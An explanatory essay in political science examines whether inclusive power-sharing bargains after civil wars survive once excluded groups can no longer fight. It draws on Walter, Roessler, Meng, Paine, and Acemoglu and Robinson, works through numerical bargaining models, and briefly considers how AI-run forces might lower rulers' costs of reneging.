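# Political inclusion when excluded groups can no longer fight

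## Inclusive bargains after civil war and the threat behind them

When a civil war ends in a settlement rather than a victory, the rebels usually hand in their weapons and send their soldiers home. In return, the government gives rebel leaders seats in parliament, ministries, a share of revenue or commands in a new national army. An inclusive bargain is an arrangement like this, in which rulers give leaders of rival groups a real share of office, income or command. An excluded group is a politically organised group with no share in central state power. Political scientists often explain inclusive bargains by the risk that a group left out will go back to war. That explanation leaves open what happens to the bargain once the group can no longer fight.

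Before they sign a peace deal, rebel leaders ask what will happen after the fighting stops. In August 1992 Afonso Dhlakama, the head of Mozambique's Renamo rebels, was close to a deal with the Frelimo government. The government had already conceded the multi-party elections Renamo wanted, but he was still not satisfied. "But what will happen 24 hours after a cease-fire is in place?" he asked. The political scientist Barbara Walter quotes him in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (1997), where she found that most of the twenty-seven months of talks were spent on guarantees rather than on the issues that had divided the two sides. Renamo signed that October, after the government had accepted United Nations troops, a new army drawn half from each side, and Renamo's continued control of its home regions until the vote.

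Dhlakama faced a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if its maker will later be able to gain by breaking it, even if the maker is sincere at the time. Frelimo could have intended to keep its promises in 1992 and still have found, a year later, that a disarmed Renamo was easy to ignore.

The language of bargains comes from research on Africa. Lindemann (2008), in *Do inclusive elite bargains matter?*, set out to explain civil war in sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of 48 countries had experienced one. *Exclusionary Elite Bargains and Civil War Onset* applies the idea to Uganda and argues that biased access to state positions makes war more likely. By contrast, Lindemann (2011), in *Inclusive Elite Bargains and the Dilemma of Unproductive Peace*, found that inclusive bargains in Zambia had helped to prevent civil war, though they had often held back economic development. All these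 bargains are between leaders, and giving a leader a ministry may or may not do much for the people he speaks for.

### Why disarmament is the dangerous moment

Civil wars seldom end by agreement. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) found that between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. The enemies held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. Walter argues that the process broke down after the sides had reached agreement.

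To make peace, the parties to a civil war have to merge into one state with one army, so each must give up the force that protects it from attack and that would let it punish a broken promise. A group that expects to be helpless at the end of this process has little reason to begin it, even if it likes the terms. By contrast, two states that make peace keep their armies behind their own borders, so if one cheats, the other is roughly where it was before the treaty.

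The obvious ways to make disarmament safer do not work very well. Disarming in stages only delays the point at which a group can no longer defend itself, and an opponent who means to attack can wait until then. A group could disarm first to prove its good faith, but the gesture might be fatal, and it is easy to fake because weapons are easy to hide. Keeping some weapons looks like bad faith even when the motive is fear. During Mozambique's peace negotiations, a Renamo officer named Antonio Timana buried a small cache of grenades in case things went badly. An outsider could not have told from the grenades alone whether he was acting out of fear or bad faith.

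A group that survives disarmament still depends on the government's promise to go on sharing power, and Walter doubts that elections can make this promise believable. If the winner can ignore the result or cancel the next vote, an aspiring despot will agree to an election as readily as a democrat. The Patriotic Front, which fought white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), complained in 1977 that the British plan left it protected by "nothing else but faith". Walter reports that Robert Mugabe, one of the Front's leaders, said that year that he would rather let Ian Smith, the white prime minister, have every seat in parliament while the Front held the army than win a majority and leave the army to Smith.

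Walter's remedy for the period of disarmament is an outside power willing to use force. All six wars in the 1940–90 data with such a guarantor ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the thirty-five without one. That comparison somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because most of the thirty-five never reached formal talks. Among the seventeen wars that did, all six with a guarantor ended in a successful settlement, as did two of the eleven without one. The gap is still wide, but it rests on few cases. The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantor, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the argument fairly well because neither side in either war had an organised army of its own to give up.

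In Walter's theory the danger is mutual, but Johnson (2020) argues in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* that it falls mainly on the rebels. A government may stand its troops down, but it never fully demobilises, and it keeps the treasury and the means to tilt an election. The rebels lose bargaining power with each step towards disarmament. *War as a commitment problem* argues more generally that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war, and a disarmament clause schedules such a shift.

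### Sharing spoils and sharing power

A cabinet seat does not always give its holder leverage over the ruler. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), a review of dictatorships, where most rulers have some rival to buy off, counts a deal as power sharing only if it provides such leverage. In a spoils transfer, rulers provide money, jobs or services that they can withdraw with little harm to themselves. The review's clearest example is the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens receive well-paid public jobs in exchange for not organising politically, and nothing in the arrangement constrains the ruler. Power sharing also divides the spoils, but it shifts power in a way that makes going back on the deal damaging for the rulers.

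That shift can come through institutions. After 1688 the English Parliament voted budgets for one year at a time, so the Crown had to keep returning to Parliament for money to govern. Courts can also bring about the shift. In 1944 the United States Supreme Court struck down whites-only primary elections. The Southern state governments were authoritarian in most respects that mattered to Black citizens, but they could not easily defy the ruling because they were part of a larger federal system. In both cases, anyone who wanted to reverse the concession had to spend effort and accept losses.

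Inclusion can also give a group a share of military power. A ruler may appoint a rival as minister of defence, take rebel units into the army, or let a group keep its own militia, as Iraqi governments did with the Kurdish Peshmerga. A minister of defence may have the same salary and housing as other ministers, but only he has direct contact with the officers who command troops, so he can credibly threaten the ruler if the ruler tries to remove him.

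Institutional and coercive enforcement are hard to tell apart in practice. A parliament may restrain a ruler because people accept its rules, or because its members could use it to organise a revolt. As long as the deal holds, an observer sees no revolt in either case. Meng and colleagues consider it an open question whether a regime can move from agreements backed by arms to agreements that rest on rules alone. They also describe a trap that arises where institutions are weak. A promise to share power through those institutions is not very credible, so the challenger needs armed force to enforce it, but could use the same force to overthrow the ruler.

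*A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast 2006) offers a wider theory of the same exchange. It classifies most societies of the past ten thousand years as limited access orders, in which a coalition of elites keeps others out of valuable activities, such as trade or founding organisations. The coalition divides the rents, which are the extra income that comes from the lack of competition. Each member of the coalition would lose that income if fighting broke out, and so has a reason to keep the peace.

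The theory starts from two "specialists in violence" who live near each other. Neither can safely disarm first, but they can agree to respect each other's land and labour, which produce more in peace than in war. If the gain from peace is large enough, neither wants to lose it by fighting. Both stay armed, and each remains strong enough to check the other and intimidate his own dependants.

North and colleagues concede that if the winner of a war could be sure that no new rival would appear, he would do better to destroy the other specialist in violence and keep everything. They reply that another specialist always arises, which has been a safe claim for most of history. This matters directly for groups that can no longer fight, because the case for sharing depends on new rivals arising. North and colleagues also say that the state does not need the support of people outside the coalition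 to survive, so those people cannot rely on its promises, whatever the constitution says.

### Necessary for what?

People who call inclusion necessary after a civil war may mean that exclusion will return the country to war, that it will cause the rulers to lose office, or that it will leave the excluded group at the rulers' mercy. These claims often go together, but one can be true without the others.

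The terms of a settlement seem to matter a good deal to whether war resumes. Johnson studied 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015, and asked whether fighting between them stopped within six months and stayed stopped for five years. For an average conflict, the model estimates about a 58 percent chance of this when the settlement includes no power sharing. The chance rises to 94 percent when the settlement writes a lasting share of power into the constitution, and falls to 22 percent when it offers only a coalition that expires after the transition. Negotiators choose these terms to suit the conflict, so the figures may partly reflect which wars were easier to end, although Johnson found no clear sign of that. Still, they suggest that giving rebel leaders posts does not always make peace more likely.

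Meng and colleagues judge the effect of power sharing on a ruler's survival to be ambiguous. A share in government makes the ruler's promises more believable, which gives a rival less reason to rebel, but it also puts the rival in a better position to stage a coup. They cite the political scientist Philip Roessler, who argues that coups are often much likelier than rebellions to displace a ruler. A president who brings a rival group into the army may therefore prevent a civil war but lose office. Inclusion can thus be unattractive to the ruler, who alone can grant it, even when it is necessary for peace. Some rulers also refuse a bargain that would keep them in office, because it would take too much of the income they want from holding it.

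For its own protection, a group needs inclusion most when it is too weak to threaten anyone. Excluding a small minority in a distant province, beaten in war and without allies, endangers neither the peace nor the president, so nothing stops the government from taking its land. A group with a strong army of its own may need seats much less, as Mugabe argued about Smith's parliament. Not every seat provides protection, however. If the group's leaders hold only a spoils transfer, the government can buy their silence and dispossess their followers.

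### Ways of being unable to fight

"Unable to fight" also covers several conditions, some easier to recover from than others. A defeated group has lost its fighters and often its organisation. A disarmed group has given up its weapons under an agreement but may still have its commanders and networks, and perhaps a few buried grenades. Its ability to return to war fades with time, and Johnson considers it unlikely that a rebel group will still be able to relaunch a war after five quiet years. Organisation matters for bargaining too. *Peace from the past* reports that excluded African groups with centralised institutions from before colonial rule were less likely to be involved in civil war, and argues that such groups could bargain more credibly with the state.

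A deterred group has kept its weapons but does not use them because it expects to lose. It is deterred only as long as the government stays strong. Iraq's Kurds moved towards de facto secession after 1991 and again after 2003, when war with the United States had weakened the Iraqi government. A technologically outmatched group may still have fighters, rifles and the will to use them, but can no longer do the government much harm. It cannot wait for the government to weaken if the machines that police it keep working when that happens. Other groups never posed much of a threat. Roessler and Ohls, as summarised by Meng and colleagues, argue that ethnic groups are best placed to revolt when they are large and live close to the capital. Many groups do not meet both conditions.

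All of these conditions concern threat capability, a group's ability to do the rulers serious harm by force, above all by contesting the capital or resuming war. Economic leverage is the ability to harm them by withholding work, taxes or trade, and a group can lose one and keep the other. Meng and colleagues draw the same distinction between revolt and exit. Medieval monarchs granted towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade, partly because merchants could hide movable wealth from the Crown. English colonisers conceded assemblies in North America because settlers could choose not to improve their farms, or not to come at all. Even peasants with almost no rights have some economic leverage, because they can work slowly and hide what they grow. North and colleagues count such resistance among the drawbacks of keeping most people outside the coalition.

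Scholars and commentators can draw three conclusions about what would happen to inclusive bargains if groups lost the ability to threaten their rulers. The first is that rulers include only groups that can hurt them if excluded, so a group will keep its share only as long as it has that power. The second is that a bargain can outlive the threat that produced it, because parliaments, courts and settled expectations can increase what rulers would lose by cancelling it. The third is that rulers have often included people for reasons other than fear, such as revenue, rivalry within the elite or conviction, and those reasons may remain after the threat is gone.

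## The view that inclusion lasts only while exclusion is dangerous

A ruler who brings a rival into government gives up posts, money and some control over events. On the view that inclusion depends on danger, he gets safety from the rival in return. If the rival could not harm him from outside, he would gain nothing in return. Meng and colleagues ask of groups that cannot punish a ruler, "Why not marginalize the challenger if doing so carries no discernible penalty?" The question applies to well-meaning rulers too, because a president's supporters expect ministries, and he cannot give them a ministry that he has given to a harmless outsider.

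Roessler and Ohls (2018), in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, apply this reasoning to states, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, whose institutions are too weak to hold a ruler to a promise. They argue that power sharing is self-enforcing only when the ruling group and its rival could each credibly threaten to recapture the state if the other shut them out. They therefore explain power sharing by who could take the capital by force, whereas other scholars had looked to outside mediators or strong formal institutions.

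The ruler shares power reluctantly, because the rival is strong enough to start a civil war and he would rather risk a coup. The ruling group's strength then restrains the rival, which would also face a war if it seized all power. If the ruling group could not fight its way back, the rival would have little reason to settle for half the cabinet.

Roessler and Ohls emphasize groups that are large and live near the capital because they see civil war as a contest for control of the state. Distance from the capital is a handicap in such a contest, since an insurgency in a remote borderland may last for decades without endangering the president. Other scholars often treat civil war as a test of whether rebels can hold out against the army, in which case mountains and distance help the rebels.

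A group's size and distance from the capital are useful measures of threat capability because a government cannot easily change them by handing out ministries. They are less useful for studying a group that has lost the ability to fight, since they would stay the same even if the army confiscated all the group's weapons.

Roessler and Ohls set out to explain how power sharing arises. Concluding that it ends when the threat does requires a further inference, but a small one in a weak state, because only the balance of threats sustains the deal there.

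### The bargain in numbers

A group's share can depend on its chance of winning a war. Suppose, for example, that control of the state is worth 100 units of rents. A war would destroy 20 units, leaving 80 for the winner, and would cost each side another 5. A group with a 30 percent chance of winning can expect 0.3 × 80 − 5 = 19 from fighting. A ruler who knows this offers 19, which the group has no reason to refuse, and keeps 81. He could expect only 0.7 × 80 − 5 = 51 from war, so sharing leaves him 30 better off, which equals the war's total cost to both sides.

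A group with a 5 percent chance of winning expects 0.05 × 80 − 5 = −1 from fighting. Fighting would leave it worse off than accepting no share at all, so the ruler offers nothing and keeps 100. The ruler has reason to offer a share only when the group's chance of winning is above 6.25 percent, the point at which its expected winnings equal the cost of fighting.

| Group's chance of winning | Group expects from war | Ruler offers | Ruler keeps in peace | Ruler expects from war | Coup risk above which sharing stops paying |
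|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | 0 | 100 | 71 | no reason to share |
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 97 | 67 | 31% |
| 30% | 19 | 19 | 81 | 51 | 37% |
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 46% |

The group's numbers, needs and rights affect the calculation only by changing its chance of winning. If that chance falls from 30 percent to 5, the group loses its whole share, even though the state is as rich as before. The result is the same whatever causes the fall, such as defeat, disarmament, or AI-run forces that the group cannot match.

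Rebel leaders have reason to break the deal before the government does. A leader who has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight today, and expects disarmament to reduce it to 5 percent, does best to leave the deal while he can still fight. Johnson calls this pre-emptive defection.

The example favors the ruler because he makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He would gain from any deal that cost him less than 49, so a group able to bargain hard might get well over 19. The example also covers only one period, so nobody can break a promise later, and an existing deal costs nothing to cancel.

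It also assumes that the ruler knows how strong the group is. Suppose he cannot tell whether its chance of winning is 5 percent or 30 percent. An offer of 19 prevents a fight in either case and leaves him 81. If he offers nothing, he keeps all 100 if the group is weak but can expect only 51 if it is strong. He does better to make the offer if he thinks there is more than about a 39 percent chance that the group is strong. A group that has lost its ability to fight might therefore keep its share until the ruler finds out.

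*Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict* offers some support for the idea that uncertainty widens coalitions. Using data on 137 states between 1946 and 2013, it argues that leaders anticipate costly conflict and form larger coalitions as they become less certain about the threats they face. In its model, leaders are uncertain about the size of radical factions within each group. Sharing power with the leaders of those factions reduces the risk of rebellion, though the risk of a coup remains.

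### How two fears could fill a cabinet

If rulers include people out of fear, the make-up of their cabinets should reflect who could hurt them. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, collected the ethnicity of cabinet ministers since independence in a panel of African countries, most of them autocracies. They found that the groups with ministers often made up more than 80 percent of the population and that leaders rarely left out a large minority, contrary to a common picture of one ethnic group monopolising the state. Each group's share of posts was roughly proportional to its share of the population, even among the most powerful ministries. The leader's own group got more than its share, but the bonus was similar to that of the party that forms a coalition in a parliamentary democracy.

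In their model, the leader forms these cabinets by bringing in enough groups to deter a revolution by those left outside, and then giving each member enough to deter a coup.

In the model, each ethnic group has an elite whose members have equal numbers of followers and decide which side those followers support. If the excluded revolt, their chance of success equals their share of the population, so a quarter of the population would win one time in four. A successful revolt removes the leader and gives the rebels a chance of a place under the next one, while a failed revolt leaves them excluded. Either way, the fighting permanently reduces the value of every government post.

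The condition for peace is fairly simple. Let *q* be the excluded share of the population and *r* the fraction of the state's value that survives a revolution. Let *T* be what a member of the elite can expect once the leader has fallen and before a successor has emerged, and *E* the value of remaining excluded in peacetime. *E* is above zero because leaders also die or fall for unrelated reasons, so waiting is worth something. The excluded stay quiet if

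*r* × [*q* × *T* + (1 − *q*) × *E*] ≤ *E*

The left side is the value of revolting, which falls as the leader brings more people in, because *q* falls. For example, suppose waiting is worth half of *T*. If a revolution would destroy a fifth of the state's value, the leader can safely exclude up to a quarter of the population. If it would destroy only a tenth, revolt is more attractive and he can exclude only about 11 percent. He must also make sure that no group already in the cabinet would gain by leaving to join the excluded.

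Once the coalition is large enough, the leader gives each member posts worth just enough to make supporting him as attractive as trying to replace him. These posts have to be valuable because the presidency brings private benefits that the president cannot share, which makes replacing him tempting.

The model counts every follower as a potential fighter. If one group's followers could no longer fight, they would add nothing to a revolution, and the leader could drop their elite from the cabinet without putting himself in more danger. He might then drop other groups' elites too. In this model a revolt by one excluded group draws in all the others, so each group's inclusion depends partly on how dangerous the excluded groups are.

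The evidence that leaders fear revolutions and coups is indirect, because a leader in the model always pays enough to prevent both. Francois and colleagues therefore have to infer the fear from the composition of cabinets. They tested and rejected alternative models without these threats, which gives their explanation some support. But a president who wanted votes, taxes or local administrators might also appoint ministers in proportion to population. Francois and colleagues also note that a proportional cabinet need not bring much to ordinary members of each group, and often does not.

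### The coup–civil war trade-off

In the numerical example so far, the ruler gives up 19 units to avoid war and keeps the other 81 with no risk of a coup. But a rival who is given a ministry or a military command may use it to remove him. If the probability of a coup is *c* and a coup would leave the ruler with nothing, sharing power is worth (1 − *c*) × 81 to him, while war is worth 51. The two are equal when *c* is about 37 percent, and at any higher risk he does better to exclude the group and fight. The last column of the table gives the corresponding limit for other groups. A ruler should tolerate more coup risk from a stronger group, because war against it would go worse for him, though a stronger group may also be more likely to stage a coup.

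Philip Roessler called this problem the coup–civil war trap in his 2016 book *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*. Hendrix, reviewing the book, explains that members of a ruling coalition cannot credibly promise not to seize power, so they build personal networks in the security services. When the ruler puts his own people in key posts to protect himself, his partners feel threatened and have a reason to strike first. He often purges them and then faces them as rebels. Roessler's cases include the breakdown of Sudan's Islamic Movement and the war in Darfur, and the collapse of Laurent Kabila's coalition in Congo, which led to the war of 1998–2003.

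*The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020) applies similar reasoning to Angola, where factions had fought for power instead of competing in elections and building institutions together. The faction that controlled the government at independence knew that its rivals would almost certainly go on fighting if it excluded them. But sharing power would have risked a coup, which was the more immediate danger. The faction therefore gave its rivals no share of power, even though they met every requirement for being dangerous.

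Such rulers fear what happened in Chad. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, recounts how a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. They were supposed to merge their forces, but before they did, the minister of defence used his own troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won.

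Paine argues that sharing power can be unattractive to a ruler even if the rival never stages a coup, because a stronger rival will ask for more. If posts and commands raise the group's chance of winning a war from 30 percent to 50, it will want 35 units and the ruler will keep 65, which is still better than the 51 he could expect from fighting at the start. But if sharing power would raise the group's chance above 67.5 percent, he would keep less than 51. He would then prefer to fight now, while he is stronger, even though a deal exists that both sides would prefer to war. The group could make that deal possible by promising not to use its new strength, but the ruler would have little reason to believe it. This is the commitment problem that Dhlakama faced as a rebel leader, applied here to the rebels' own promises.

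Meng and colleagues combine these calculations into three conditions for a self-interested ruler to share power. The excluded group must be able to credibly threaten to punish him if he refuses (challenger credibility). Once included, it must be willing to refrain from harming him (challenger willingness). The ruler must also be willing to accept the constraints and lost income that come with sharing power (ruler willingness). Paine calls exclusion opportunistic when the first condition fails, strategic when the second fails, and greedy when the third fails.

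The group with a 5 percent chance of winning faces opportunistic exclusion, meaning that the ruler shuts it out simply because he can. Meng and colleagues give an example from inside the elite. Ahmadou Ahidjo took office in Cameroon without broad support and was vulnerable to a coup, so he had to share power. But Félix Houphouët-Boigny came to power in Côte d'Ivoire as the father of the nation, and his colleagues could not threaten him in the same way.

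Angola was a case of strategic exclusion, in which the ruler expected his partners to turn on him. Scholars disagree about how common this is. Roessler assumes that African rulers can seldom make believable promises, so a rival who is included gains the means to attack but little reason to stay loyal. Meng argues in her own work that posts and institutional concessions can make a rival secure enough to remain loyal. Paine suggests that this varies by country. After independence, power sharing tended to fail in countries with large precolonial states, where wars, slave raiding and indirect colonial rule had left little trust. Elsewhere, rulers usually shared the spoils through cabinet posts without setting off a struggle inside the government.

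In greedy exclusion, the ruler chooses income over lasting safety. He keeps the excluded group weak for as long as he can and accepts that a war may come later. A ruler may also be unwilling to include the group because of the people around him. Generals may refuse to serve beside men who killed their comrades, and members of a ruling group who believe in their own superiority may tolerate a long war to preserve it.

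Under these conditions, a disarmed group is a safe partner because it has little ability to stage a coup, but the ruler has no need to buy it off. He may still want its leaders in his cabinet to dilute the influence of more dangerous ministers. They would receive a spoils transfer, which he could withdraw once he no longer needed them.

### Whether governments include the groups they fear

Simply comparing how often groups with and without a share of power fight can misjudge how well power sharing prevents conflict. If governments mainly include the groups most likely to rebel, the included groups were more dangerous to begin with, and power sharing will look less effective than it is. If governments instead keep out the groups they expect to betray them, the included groups were already less dangerous, and power sharing will look more effective than it is.

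Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* deals with this by modelling the government's choice and the group's response together. The model resembles the numerical example, except that the government offers a fixed share and the group may doubt that the share will last. A weak group never fights, so the government excludes it. A moderately strong group fights only if the government excludes it, and so may get a share. An overwhelmingly strong group fights whatever the government does, so the government excludes it and prepares for war.

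How strong a group must be to count as "overwhelming" depends on how much it trusts the promise of a share. Suppose the share is worth 30 percent of the prize and war would do the group damage equal to 10 percent of the prize. If the group fully believes the promise, it will accept the share when its chance of winning is at most 40 percent. If it values the promised share at half that amount, the limit falls to 25 percent. Institutions that make the promise more credible can therefore make a deal possible with a group that would otherwise be too strong to include.

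Wucherpfennig tested the model on 853 politically relevant ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2017. The data include 221 outbreaks of conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. He measured a group's strength by its population relative to the groups in government, and the credibility of institutions by how far legislatures, courts and similar bodies constrained the executive.

Weak groups seldom had a share of power. The chance of inclusion rose steadily with a group's size where institutions were strong, and the largest groups were almost certain to be in government. Where institutions were weak, the chance rose only until the group was about as large as the ruling group, and then fell. Wucherpfennig points to Syria, where the ruling Alawites were about 13 percent of the population and the Sunnis 65 percent. The Alawites could reasonably fear that the Sunnis would use a share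 of power to take the rest and persecute them.

These results fit the view well for weak groups. They also match Roessler and Ohls's claim that power sharing in weak states depends on a balance between the two sides. Under strong institutions that balance seems unnecessary, since the largest groups are the most likely to be in government. On these results, the claim about mutual threats holds only where little else can enforce a promise.

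Wucherpfennig also found that power sharing reduces the risk of conflict, and that a conventional estimate understates the average effect by almost 20 percent. Many power-sharing governments have collapsed into war, but many of those had taken in groups that were likely to fight anyway, so their collapse is weaker evidence that power sharing causes war. The conventional estimate needs correcting only because governments act on the danger they expect, so the finding is consistent with the view that fear drives inclusion.

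Population is only a rough measure of danger. A large group has more potential fighters than a small one, but also more voters, taxpayers and officials. Wucherpfennig also uses relative population to represent the share of power a group would receive, so his estimates cannot show how much of the pattern comes from fear of war. He counts bloodless coups as peaceful power sharing, so his results show that sharing power makes armed conflict less likely, but not whether it makes the ruler safer.

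### Violence among the included, and dangerous groups left out

Inclusion does not remove the reasons for political violence. *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict*, by Wimmer, Cederman and Min, found that armed rebellion was more likely in states that excluded large parts of the population because of their ethnicity, and that violent infighting was more likely when many competing elites shared power.

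In fifteen African states, militia violence grew between 1997 and 2016 even though cabinets on average represented groups making up about 85 percent of the population. Attacks on the state and fighting between armed groups had no clear relationship to the share of the population whose groups had a minister. Both were more common where cabinet posts were not divided in proportion to the size of the groups represented. The figures cover whole countries, so excluded groups may have carried out some of the attacks.

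This counts against the expectation that a broad cabinet will bring general peace. It counts less against the view that rulers reward those who can hurt them, because politicians inside a government may use militias to demand more from the ruler. It does suggest that rulers can have reason to reward a group that is unable to retake the capital. If Roessler and Ohls overestimate how much violence a group must be capable of to gain concessions, a group that could no longer win a civil war might still use smaller attacks to bargain.

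Cases where rulers exclude dangerous rivals, as in Angola, are stronger evidence against the simplest form of the view. They show that being dangerous is not enough to win a share of power, since a ruler may find a group too threatening to include or may refuse to give it what it demands. But the view is mainly a warning that groups that are not dangerous cannot count on keeping their share, and these cases do not contradict that. Refuting it would require examples of groups that could do their rulers little harm, by force or otherwise, and still kept a share that the rulers wanted back.

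Most of this evidence compares strong groups with weak ones rather than following one group as it weakens. A group's population and distance from the capital usually change slowly, while an army can disappear in a year. The evidence therefore better explains which groups get into government than how long a group stays there after losing its army. In the one-period example, a group that lost its army would lose its place at once, because nothing the two sides had built together would affect the ruler's choice.

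## The view that institutions can outlast the threat that created them

Real bargains usually last for years. By the time a ruler wants to cancel one, he may have to close a parliament, defy a court or call off an election. If he would lose more than he would gain by doing so, the other side can keep its share even after losing its army. On this view, a group has to be dangerous when it makes the bargain, but not necessarily afterwards.

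The best-known version of the argument is about why the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote when they could expect those people to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites feared revolution, and that the poor would believe a promise of future redistribution only if they had the vote. The two economists shared the 2024 Nobel economics prize with Simon Johnson for studies of how institutions form and affect prosperity (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences*, 2024).

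### Why a promise of money is not enough

In the model, a small rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor would gain nothing from a revolt. Occasionally they would gain, and a revolt then always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and leaves the elite with nothing. At the start of each year both sides learn whether a revolt is worthwhile. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and sets the tax rate, and the poor decide whether to revolt. Everyone gets an equal share of the tax revenue, so taxes move money from rich to poor.

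For example, suppose the poor are 80 percent of the population and earn 50 a year each, while members of the elite earn 300. No government can tax income at more than 30 percent, because people would switch to untaxable work at home. At that rate a poor person ends up with 65 a year. A revolution destroys 52 percent of the economy and gives each poor person 60 a year from what is left. If people value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, an income that lasts forever is worth ten times its yearly amount.

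| What happens in a year when the poor could revolt | Worth to a poor person |
|---|---|
| The elite never pays anything | 500 |
| The elite pays the maximum tax in dangerous years, which are one in ten | 528.5 |
| The poor revolt | 600 |
| The elite pays the maximum tax in dangerous years, which are eight in ten | 623 |
| The elite extends the vote | 650 |

The elite would rather pay the poor only in years when the poor could revolt. But if such years come once in ten, the poor know that the payments will probably stop next year. They value the elite's offer at 528.5 and a revolution at 600, so they revolt. The elite can prevent this by extending the vote, because the poor majority will then set the tax rate every year, including the years when it could not have revolted. This costs each member of the elite 60 a year, but in a revolution they would lose everything.

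The poor can gain less from a more persistent threat. If they could revolt in eight years out of ten, the threat would usually be there to enforce a promise of money, and they would accept that without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it. A group has more reason to insist on power sharing, rather than settle for a spoils transfer, when its strength is about to fade. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, disputes how well the model fits the history of the vote, arguing that it rests partly on a misreading of Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the 1832 reform.

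The line between the two cases is also less sharp than the original model implied. If revolt were possible one year in five, the elite could pay the maximum tax now and put off extending the vote until the next dangerous year. The poor would value this offer at 611 and accept the delay. If revolt were possible one year in ten, they would value it at only 586, and the elite would have to extend the vote at once. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) revised the proposition behind this result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. In response, *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) lets the elite concede power by degrees. Tsarist Russia made a partial concession of this kind in 1864, when the tsar responded to unrest in several provinces by creating the *zemstvo*, a local council that could raise taxes and spend them on local services.

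### What it costs to take a concession back

In the 2000 model, the elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but say that once people have the vote and have formed parties, shutting them out again is relatively difficult. Yet France, which introduced universal male suffrage after a revolution in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men two years later, a year before Louis Napoleon's coup.

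In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) model an elite that can take power back by a coup. The elite compares the taxes it would save with the income the coup would destroy. If a coup is very costly, the poor can tax as they like and democracy is safe. If it is somewhat less costly, they can still keep democracy by lowering taxes during recessions, when a coup would disrupt less income. If it is less costly still, even a tax rate of zero will not stop the elite, and the country moves in and out of democracy. Argentina had effective male suffrage from 1912, but coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and it returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983. The model predicts such swings in very unequal countries, because the poor there vote for higher taxes, which gives the rich more to gain from a coup.

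The same comparison applies to a post-war bargain. Suppose the ruler gives up 19 units a year to a group with a 30 percent chance of winning a war, and the group then loses its army. Cancelling the deal would save him 19 units this year and every year after, which is worth 19 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 190. If the reversal cost, meaning what he would lose by cancelling, is above 190, the deal holds even though the group can no longer threaten him. But if new technology cuts that cost to 50, perhaps because machines can put down the protests that would follow, he cancels the deal without any change in the constitution. The group might keep part of its share by asking for less, as the poor do in recessions. At 5 units a year, cancelling would gain him only 50, which is no more than the reversal cost.

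This calculation assumes that the ruler keeps the 19 units for good. In the 2001 model, an elite that stages a coup may face another threat of revolution in a later recession and have to restore democracy. Suppose the disarmed group has a 20 percent chance each year of recovering and forcing the ruler to restore the deal. Cancelling is then worth only 19 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 68, so a reversal cost of 100 is enough to protect the group, though it would be too low if the group could never recover. A threat that nobody can currently carry out can therefore help preserve a bargain, as long as it might return. If it can't return, the bargain lasts only if the reversal cost is high enough by itself.

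A more secure ruler is also harder to restrain. If he values next year's income at 0.95 of this year's, perhaps because he is more confident of staying in office, the same 19 units are worth 380. A technology that made his rule safer could therefore increase what he would gain by cancelling the deal while reducing what he would lose.

### Where the cost comes from

Some of the reversal cost depends on people who could use force. In a theory by the economist Roger Myerson, which Meng and colleagues summarize, a ruler needs agents to defend his regime, and they will not make the effort unless they trust him to reward them afterwards. A court or parliament where they can talk makes his promise believable, because if he cheats one of them, the others will know and they can punish him together. The ruler accepts this constraint because he needs their effort. If machines could defend the regime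 instead, he would have less to fear from breaking his word, even if the parliament still met.

A ruler may also have reasons to preserve institutions that do not depend on the threat of force. Letting courts decide against him may attract investment and make him look more legitimate, and he puts both at risk if he shuts the courts down. These reasons matter most to a group that has permanently lost the ability to fight. However, they may restrain a ruler less than the threat of force does in countries coming out of civil war, where a president can often replace judges or override a term limit without losing much.

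An institution is especially weak before it starts to work. In a model by Robert Powell, which Meng and colleagues also describe, a ruler who agrees to share power can still try to stop the deal from taking hold. If he is likely to succeed, the other side refuses the deal in the first place. In Sudan in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months, but little prevented it from breaking the promise, and it was still in power in 2022.

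Rulers may also refuse to create an institution because it would become too strong. Fearon and Francois, whom Meng and colleagues also discuss, consider elites who hand over power under a constitution that protects their privileges. At first, these elites can defend their privileges by threatening a coup. After many years out of office, they may have lost their influence in the army, and the new majority can then rewrite the constitution. Elites who foresee this may never agree to hand over power. An institution that could permanently protect the weak might therefore be hard to obtain from rulers who understood its effects.

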